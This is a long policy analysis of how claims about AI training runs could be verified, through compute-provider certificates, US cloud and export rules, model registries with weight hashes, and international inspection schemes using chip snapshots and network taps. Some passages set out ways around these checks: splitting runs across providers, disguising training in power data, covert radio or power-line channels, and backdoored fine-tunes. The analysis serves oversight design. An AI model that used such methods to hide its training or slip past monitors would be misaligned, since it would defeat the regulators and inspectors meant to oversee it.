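Such a certificate covers only part of claim (c), the amount of computing. It can't show which weights the run produced or what data it used, and it can't rule out further training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues hope that protected areas of the chip will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest of their work.

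### US rules from 2021 to 2026

The American rules for cloud companies began as a response to hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Banks call this practice "know your customer", or KYC.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the idea to AI. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations a second over a fast network had to report their existence and location. The cluster in the example reaches only 3 × 10^19 operations a second, so its owner would not have had to report it, although a customer could use it to cross the training threshold in about three months. The order also started the process of writing rules to make cloud companies report foreign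 customers who trained large models.

The Commerce Department followed with a draft regulation in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to a law firm's summary, EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, cloud companies would have had to run a customer identification programme, answer for foreign resellers of their services, and report any foreign transaction that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty is broadly worded, given that cloud companies can't see their customers' code.

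According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the department received 522 comments, and some commenters warned that well-meaning developers would move to providers outside the United States. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but objected that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and hurt American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues favoured a rule that would cover only customers working at the largest scale but would include American ones, whom the draft left out.

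President Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the developers' duty to report. The draft regulation seems never to have been finalized. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. The government could still revive the identity checks, because the 2021 order rests on a national emergency over cyber attacks that the president extended again in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

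KYC requirements have since returned through export controls. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips seemed able to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2026 the department made KYC checks against unauthorised remote use a condition for certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

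Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that linked sites are counted together, and that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. The rule also covers customers who train models for restricted companies, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may need to find out about their customers' customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill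 to give it such powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, which leaves room to dispute the rule's legal basis.

The threshold in this rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. If the chips in the example reach their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The threshold measures capacity, so nobody has to estimate utilisation. But the rule targets companies from restricted countries, and it doesn't require a provider to certify how much computing an American developer's run used.

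### Providers with a stake in the answer

The case for providers assumes that they are independent of developers, and many are not. Google trains its models in its own data centres. In early 2024, Microsoft had close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, and the US Federal Trade Commission had just opened an inquiry into such partnerships. Heim and colleagues, writing at the time, concede that these arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A provider that owns part of a developer profits when the developer's model comes out on time. Even a provider without a stake may hesitate to report a customer that rents 30,000 chips. A provider that builds its own models may instead be tempted to make trouble for a rival or to study the rival's usage records.

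Heim and colleagues propose separating the roles. Regulators could require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships. A milder version would put metering in a unit with its own signing key and no duties in sales or AI research. This would help against a salesman who wants to please a customer, but much less against the chief executive, who can usually overrule the unit.

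A developer that owns its data centres has only this kind of separation to rely on, because a second signature from the same company adds almost nothing. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to such a company, even if it called its use "internal". They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspection, and lessons from how financial regulators treat corporations that run their own banks. The proposal is weakest where the largest models are trained, because several of the leading developers own their data centres or come close to it.

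Outside audits could help with both kinds of company. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They were writing about the security of AI developers, but the options for compute providers would be similar. A government agency could inspect providers, or approved outside assessors could do so as a condition of federal business or of an industry certificate. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect the voluntary industry scheme to have the least power over companies. An auditor would at least have other documents to compare with the compute records. A provider that understated a customer's chip-hours would also have to explain its invoices, chip purchases and electricity bill, although a company that serves only itself sends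 no invoices.

A meter on the power supply could give the auditor evidence that the provider doesn't control. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, so its power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise in the paper hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. The power data came from a simulation, so the detector has not yet been shown to work on a real data centre. It would also reveal only that training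 was happening, so an auditor would still need the provider's records to judge whether a run had passed 10^26 operations.

### Split runs, foreign machines and trade secrets

A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting up a run. This is called compute structuring, after the bank customers who split up large deposits to avoid having them reported. Suppose the developer in the example achieves 45% utilisation but rents from one provider for the first 45 days and from another for the rest. Each provider sees about 5.2 × 10^25 operations and can truthfully certify that its customer stayed well under the threshold.

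Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer using 30,000 chips is on course for the threshold even if it leaves before reaching it. They also argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to hide it under a threshold set just above current models. This argument works for runs far over the threshold, but a developer could hide a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations by splitting it between two providers.

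Running the parts at the same time used to be impractical, because the machines had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods have made it significantly more feasible. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. Providers could look for the traffic between sites, but according to the paper they would probably struggle unless they shared information with each other.

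Sharing this information could expose trade secrets. The number of chips a developer rents, and the dates, could reveal to a competitor how large its next model is and roughly when to expect it. Heim and colleagues would have providers keep detailed records to themselves and report only when they suspect a violation or the law requires it. A provider can also certify that a run is below 10^26 without giving the figure. But two such certificates can't be added together, so to catch a run divided between providers, either somebody has to see the actual numbers or the providers need a way to compute the sum without revealing its parts.

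People may not accept a foreign provider's signature on a certificate. A developer can also move its work to a country with looser rules, and a government there may welcome the business. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the one that coordinates money-laundering rules, and consider making access to advanced chips depend on taking part. The November rule also uses chips as leverage, but for the narrower purpose of keeping computing from restricted companies. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that US surveillance orders gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Customers abroad might reasonably distrust American providers too, and wonder whether the US government could make them hand over other data or sign certificates.

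### Two signatures on one record

Countersigning would combine what the developer knows with what the provider has measured. When a run ends, the developer signs a record containing the hash of the final weights, a description of the data and the amount of computing it says it used. The provider checks that amount against its meters and signs the same record, stating that it vouches only for the customer's identity, the chips, the dates and the possible range for the number of operations. If the developer split the run across providers, each signs for its own share, and the record shows the total.

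A developer that wanted to understate its computing would then need a provider willing to sign a false statement. The developer could still leave a second provider off the record, however, and the meters wouldn't reveal that it had submitted the hash of weights from a different run. The two signatures are also weaker evidence when one company owns part of the other, so the record should disclose any such stake.

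## The case for a government registry

A developer that leaves a second compute provider off a countersigned record may well go undetected, because neither signer can demand to see the other company's books. A government can demand to see company books, and it could require developers and providers to report large training runs to one office. That office could add up the parts of a split run without showing any company's figures to competitors. The government could also make it an offence to file a false report or fail to file one.

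A state can fine a developer that lies or shut it out of the market, while customers who catch the lie can switch to another developer. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting fines as a share of turnover. It cites Volkswagen, which had to pay $4.3 billion, about 1.9% of a year's turnover, for software that cheated American emissions tests.

A government office also tends to outlast the companies that report to it. If a developer goes bankrupt and its website disappears, a hospital still running a model it downloaded from that developer could check the model's entry in the government registry.

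Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that registration is an ordinary tool of government. American law already requires it for cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, but not for AI models. Hadfield argues that officials need information about a technology before they can decide sensibly whether to regulate it, and that most of what they know about leading models is what the developers have chosen to tell them.

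### What developers would file

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) set out the original proposal a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Registration would be required above a threshold set slightly higher than GPT-4's capabilities. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the weights and data files themselves. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed deceptive information could lose its registration.

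Under the 2026 version, developers would also report which tests they have run and what they know about the model's risks. They wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Buyers would do much of the enforcement, since businesses would face penalties for using a model without checking that it was registered. Hadfield suggests that the businesses' software might check every time it sends the model a request. Officials could then halt a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Suspension would work less well for models that anyone can download, because copies would keep running on machines that officials can't see.

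McKernon and colleagues describe the proposal in more detail. The main threshold is 10^26 operations of training. Other thresholds cover the amount of data and the size of the model, and a much lower one, 10^23 operations, applies to models trained mainly for fields such as biological weapons or cyber attacks. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the three papers develop a single proposal and shouldn't count as independent support for it.

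The developer would register a model before the public gets access to it and review the entry twice a year. The amount of computing it reports would have to be within 10% of an independent assessment, and a provider's compute accounting would be an obvious source for that assessment. The entry would give the amount and kinds of training data. It would not give the data's sources at first, because McKernon and colleagues expect developers to fight that requirement. Hadfield's 2026 version does include sources. Only approved officials could read the entries, but the public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model.

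McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but decided against it for now, because developers don't yet know a model's capabilities partway through training and many experimental models never reach the public. But late filing makes the register less useful for certification, because without an earlier entry, nobody could use it to detect a swap of the weights between the end of training and the release.

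The proposed form also has no field for a hash. Each model would get a unique identifier, and its developer would get a digital certificate to show to customers. A hospital could confirm that a model with the right name was registered, but not that the files on its own servers were that model.

### Descriptions, hashes and approvals

McKernon and colleagues propose a descriptive register, which lists models and what their developers say about them. A hash register would also record the hash of every released set of weights and, ideally, of the checkpoints saved during training. An approval register would list only models that officials had cleared for release. The table shows how far each register supports the four claims.

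| Design | (a) released file | (b) this run | (c) data, code, computing | (d) behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive register | no link to any file | no evidence | the developer's word, with penalties for lying | the developer's own test results |
| Hash register | strong evidence | some evidence, if checkpoints are filed as the run proceeds | the developer's word about one identified file | test results for one identified file |
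| Approval register | strong only if it also holds hashes | depends on what officials inspect | depends on what officials inspect | officials' own tests, if they run any |

Adding hashes to the register would take little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of 1,000 checkpoints would fit into 32 kilobytes. The hashes would help most when someone steals a developer's signing key. The thief can sign altered weights, but the hash of those weights won't match the one in the register. Recipients could therefore check the weights without relying on the developer's key, provided that the government keeps its own key secure.

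Hashes of checkpoints help with claim (b) if the developer files each one when it saves the checkpoint. The developer then can't make up a different history for the model later, when a regulator or court asks about it. It could still file checkpoints from one run and describe another, so the dates limit what a dishonest developer can do but don't prove that its description is true.

A descriptive registry attaches a safety score to a model's name, and the developer can change the model while keeping the name. Recording a hash of the weights ties the score to one specific set of weights, as it does in a developer's signed claim.

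Requiring government approval goes further than requiring registration. Hadfield and colleagues would make registration a condition of release, but their office would register any model whose developer had filled in the form properly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that developers should release the most advanced models only when the government can assure the public that they are aligned and safe, because acting after a misaligned model is out may be too late. It acknowledges that approval would raise new legal questions in the United States, including free speech questions under the First Amendment.

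McKernon and colleagues oppose adding a licence to an early register, since no test can yet show that a leading model is safe. An approval register without hashes would also let a developer have one set of weights approved and release another.

### What the law requires in 2026

None of the main filing systems for AI requires developers to put a hash of a model's weights on an official register. China set up a national register of algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to generative AI. According to McKernon and colleagues, a provider must file its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The register's main aim is to manage how these systems affect public opinion. Hadfield notes that a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 would also require a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard bank correctly. This brings China closest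 to an approval register, but the test covers a model's answers and does not establish where its weights came from.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, to enter basic details in an EU database, although an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations of training. The Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk.

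The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has the nearest thing to a filed hash. Its documentation form includes a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, if available. But the developer keeps the form and supplies it on request, so a hospital checking a model has nowhere to look up the hash.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on publication instead of registration. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

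New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a registry. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the bill introduced in January to rewrite the act, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate such models in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The requirement is due to start on 1 January 2027.

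The statement identifies the company, not the model. It gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported facts change, and the office publishes a list of companies that have filed. The developer also publishes a short report on each new model with its release date, its intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. None of these documents has to contain a hash. However, the office may consider further reporting requirements, so it seems it could ask for hashes without a new law.

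The penalties for the statement are small. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any covered company. The maximum penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk is higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but this is still far less than the share of revenue McKernon and colleagues propose.

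The bill requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and to report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 72 hours. But an unauthorised change to the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder planted a backdoor that nobody had yet used, the developer might not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

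### Checking the entries

A registry records what developers report about themselves, and the threat of a fine deters false reports only if someone might discover them. Volkswagen's filings did not reveal that it was cheating on emissions tests. Researchers found the problem by measuring what its cars emitted on the road.

Early experience with incident reports isn't encouraging. The EU act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be partly to blame. OpenAI may not have broken any rule, but officials who depended on its reports would not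 have learned of the RubyGems incident.

A buyer such as a bank can check whether a model is registered, but it can't tell whether the developer's filing is true. Officials may struggle to tell too. McKernon and colleagues admit that regulators find descriptions of a model's design hard to verify, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

The obvious remedy is outside checking, but proposals differ on who should do it. McKernon and colleagues want the government to do most of the work itself so that it builds up expertise. As warnings, they cite American regulators letting Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft and relying on private credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield, one of those colleagues, also promotes "regulatory markets", an idea developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a required outcome, for instance that a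 model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators licensed by the government would design and apply the tests.

Under that scheme each developer would choose its own regulator, much as bond issuers chose their rating agencies. As a safeguard, Hadfield would require the private regulators to keep showing the government that their methods achieve the outcome. This is enough only if officials can recognise a lenient regulator, which takes some of the same expertise as checking the models themselves.

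State legislators haven't settled whether to require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, early versions of the New York act and a draft of California's SB 53 required it, but both states dropped the requirement. Illinois has kept it in a recently approved bill, SB 315. CSIS also says that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered compute providers. Without reports from providers, a state office has nothing to compare a developer's figures with.

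### Fine-tuned copies and new versions

Developers often change their models, and each new set of weights has its own hash. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models, and by 2024 there were at least fifty under that name. McKernon and colleagues would let one entry cover a whole family. A developer would file a full new entry only if a version exceeded the family's previous best by about 20% in size, computing, data or some dangerous capability, or if it came out more than two years after the first. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name.

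This works for officials who want to track what models can do, but much less well for users worried about tampering. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training and can still change a model's behaviour drastically. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which researchers easily removed the safety training. A fine-tuned version with a backdoor could stay well below every 20% threshold, and the register would then list only its name.

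A hash register could keep the family rule for the long form and still require a hash for each version that a developer releases. Fifty hashes take up 1.6 kilobytes, so the burden would be trivial. Copies that other people have fine-tuned or compressed are harder to cover, because no office could list them all. If a user's copy wasn't on the list, she would learn only that it wasn't an official release, which she probably knew already. The register could confirm the original model that the copy's maker claims to have started with, but not what the maker did to it afterwards.

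Hashes don't help people who use a model over the internet. Checking the registration with every request, as Hadfield suggests, would show them that the model they asked for is registered, but not whether that model answered.

### Thieves and forgers

A central list of every leading model would attract spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records. The main protection they propose is to collect little information. Developers would keep the weights, as in the 2023 proposal, and would not have to reveal where their data centres are. But the suggested fields include the results of tests in which experts attack a model, including successful attempts to get past its safeguards. A thief could use those results immediately, so officials might do better to inspect them at the developer's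 office than to store them.

Forgery would matter more for certification. An intruder able to edit entries could replace the hash of a genuine model with the hash of a poisoned one, and every user who checked the register would then accept the poisoned files. Keeping the hashes secret would make the swap easier to hide. If the office published them, companies and other governments could keep their own copies and notice when an entry changed.

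Publication would do little harm because a hash reveals nothing about the weights. The dates of checkpoint hashes are more sensitive, as they could show competitors when a run started and how it was going. The office could withhold the dates until the model's release.

### The American federal record

The US government has no public register of models, but in 2026 it began to influence which ones could be released. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. A classified test would determine which models qualify. Their developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on the framework states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence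 or "preclearance" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The rule reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

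On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models about three weeks after imposing them.

The administration presents this as a quick response to a specific danger. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on the department's evaluation of the risks the two models "now presented".

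*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. It contends that other developers could hardly treat the government's requests as voluntary after watching Anthropic lose access to its market. It cites a July news report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The think tank accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never gave the president this power and that officials use it in near-total secrecy.

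The legal basis for the directive looks thin. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that the directive departed from the department's long-held view of remote access. One ground for the controls was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The firm says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on that ground is "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

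Both descriptions fit much of what happened. The controls were a response to a reported weakness and lasted less than a month, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a licence. But what matters to the critics is that, even without a formal licensing rule, a developer can see what may happen if it refuses a request.

The government finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, advocacy groups sent the president a letter urging the framework's release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

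The secrecy also limits what the reviews can certify, since the public learns at most that the government did not object. The order doesn't mention recording a hash of the weights that officials test, and outsiders can't see whether the framework does. If it doesn't, officials may be unable to show later that the model they examined is the one the developer released.

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. The White House said in December that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the first auditors may have to start without them. The auditors could provide the independent checking that a descriptive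 register lacks if they examine the companies' claims about particular models and publish their findings.

### Limiting what officials can do

The events of June are relevant to any register that officials can use to stop a model. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other, or that holds back one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's because the president's family has invested in that rival. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. That last case would be the worst for users, because the government would be vouching for a model whose behaviour it had altered.

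Supporters of a descriptive register can reply that it gives officials little discretion, since they only check whether a form is complete and honest. That was broadly true of the 2023 proposal but is less true of the off-switch, because deciding that a risk is serious enough to suspend a registration requires the same kind of judgement as refusing a licence. McKernon and colleagues say their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off-switches among the policies it would make possible. Confidential filing adds to the problem, because the rules that protect trade secrets could also hide favouritism.

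The Center for American Progress wants Congress to define the power to restrict a model rather than abolish it, with a time limit, compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A registry law could adopt the same limits. Officials would keep developers' filings confidential but publish every suspension and the reasons for it, and a developer could challenge a suspension in court. These safeguards would have helped in June, when Anthropic's customers lost both models overnight under a legal theory that no court had tested.

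A legislature could also create a register whose staff would accept, date and publish hashes but have no power to suspend anything. CSIS finds that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit the shutdown duty that made SB 1047 so controversial, so such a register might meet less resistance. A corrupt official could do little beyond refusing or falsifying an entry, and the developer would notice either. The government would need a separate law to stop a dangerous model.

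## The case for inspection that trusts no single certifier

A register whose staff can only date and publish hashes would protect developers from their own government, but it would do little to reassure a rival government. China has no more reason to believe an American registry's entries about American models than the United States has to believe a Chinese registry's entries about Chinese ones. Developers, compute providers and governments can each gain from a false certificate in some situation. When the certificate is meant to reassure a rival state, all three may gain from the same falsehood, since a government can order the companies on its territory to support its account. The remaining option is to collect evidence that a suspicious party can check for itself.

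Much of the later work builds on a 2023 design. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could tell whether a company or another government had carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time.)

### Snapshots, transcripts and a list of chips

Shavit's design starts with each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the weights in its memory, hash them, and store the hash where the owner can't change it. In a large run, each chip's weights are only a slice of the model. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them could load harmless weights just beforehand.

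The developer would also keep a training transcript of the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. When an inspector found the hash of a slice of weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides would then rerun short parts of the transcript on machines they both trusted to see whether it led to those weights. Shavit acknowledges that nobody yet has a provably secure way to detect a faked transcript.

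Finally, governments would track chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners, so that inspectors could pick chips at random from the whole stock. Shavit thought this practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of this class in 2023. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips to a neutral site.

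Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of an owner's chips, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of them and finding one trace is enough to detect it. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips that each save a snapshot about every ten days. A year-long run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 4,000 of those chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

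Smaller runs are harder to catch. To find runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with ten million faster chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the rules allow, because a snapshot can't prove a violation until the run has passed the limit. Governments could compensate by halving the limit.

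Shavit points out several gaps in the design. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Some AI chips run climate models and other unrelated work, and until inspectors can tell these jobs from training, owners would have to exempt some chips from monitoring. A chipmaker could also collude with its government to hide an off-switch for the logging in the firmware.

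### Watching the cables

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to do without any trusted chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and presents the design as a working draft for experts to correct. The design assumes the most hostile case, in which the data centre's operator is a government acting together with all its companies, and the inspector is a similar bloc that would like to steal the operator's weights.

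Neither side could trust a chip that the other might have tampered with, and Cankaya doubts that any examination could rule out tampering. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving a component. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

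Cankaya's system therefore leaves the AI chips as they are and records what passes along the cables.

1. Inspectors draw a perimeter around a group of servers, so that all data going in or out passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it.
2. The signed hashes go to the inspecting side over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
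3. The operator keeps the plain data. It also writes a log of what each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, which has no ordinary network connection.
5. At least three sets of machines there, with different suppliers and software, check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it obeyed the rules. The operator trusts one set, the inspecting side another and a third party the last.
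6. The machines compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the facility on a fibre that both sides can read. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation starts.

Suppose the operator used some of the servers for a forbidden run and sent the weights out overnight. The tap has hashed that traffic, and the inspecting side already holds the hashes. If it asks for the data from that period, the operator can refuse, supply false data that don't match the hashes, or supply the true data, which don't fit the declared work. Refusing or supplying false data fails the check, and supplying the true data leads to an investigation. The inspecting side doesn't need to check much to deter this. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, it can be 95% confident that no more than about one record in a thousand is false.

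Repeating a computation takes powerful AI chips, which may be sabotaged. Cankaya would use a very simple device to control them. It would give the chips the inputs but withhold the result that the operator claimed, so that a sabotaged chip couldn't simply return it. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software, so cheaters would have to fool methods that didn't exist when they cheated.

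All of this depends on guarding the building. Cankaya lists what inspectors would have to watch, what they could check occasionally, and what neither side should trust.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | people entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the servers; the cables of taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Random inspection | optical splitters and one-way links; sensors; who made each device; tamper seals |
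| No trust, even after inspection | chips that the side relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that it neither wrote at home nor can prove correct |

If the operator could send data out by radio or through the power lines, the hashes would no longer cover all the data that left. Cankaya proposes using jamming and filters to keep these channels below about a kilobit a second, which is easier than blocking them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out the seven-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take about three and a half years.

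Small leaks into a data centre matter more than small leaks out of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a tap for the edge of a data centre, notes that users' prompts are free-form text, so an accomplice could hide instructions in them. It also states that such a tap prevents the results of a covert computation from leaving, but doesn't directly prevent the computation.

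The design is less complete for training than for models that answer users. Servers that answer users can sit in separate perimeters of a few hundred chips each. Training may need one perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on internal links that carry far more data. Cankaya suggests that rival states might also require developers to commit every checkpoint, with its training data, to at least one independent body. Machines in the sealed facility could then rerun part of the training between two committed checkpoints. This would give inspectors evidence for claims (b) and (c), that the weights came from this run and that the run used the stated data, without showing them the weights or the data.

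### Joint approval before a run

If inspectors find a forbidden run only after it has finished, the model already exists. Under joint approval, a large run could start only after every party, or in some versions a majority, had signed for it with its own key. Ansari likens this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 grades joint approval "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has worked out who should hold the keys, how to manage them, what happens when a signatory doesn't answer, or how much delay the procedure would add. Physical inspection gets the top grade because it needs no new technology, although it takes a lot of labour and can't run continuously. The taxonomy places methods for proving how a model was trained between the two, as needing research and development.

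Choosing a voting rule also looks difficult. If approval must be unanimous, any government can hold back a competitor by refusing to sign. If a majority is enough, a state that expects to lose the votes has little reason to install chips that enforce the results. Joint approval also can't replace inspection, because the parties would be approving a plan, and somebody would still have to check that the actual run matched it.

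### Six layers, three of them human

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, to avoid depending on any one method. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
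| Features in AI chips | the chips' own logs | a hostile supplier could sabotage them |
| Network taps | data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | power use and similar readings, compared with the declared work | limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff who report violations | accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | inconsistencies in what staff say | staff may lie well |
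| National intelligence | spies, intercepted signals, hacking | other countries can't easily check it |

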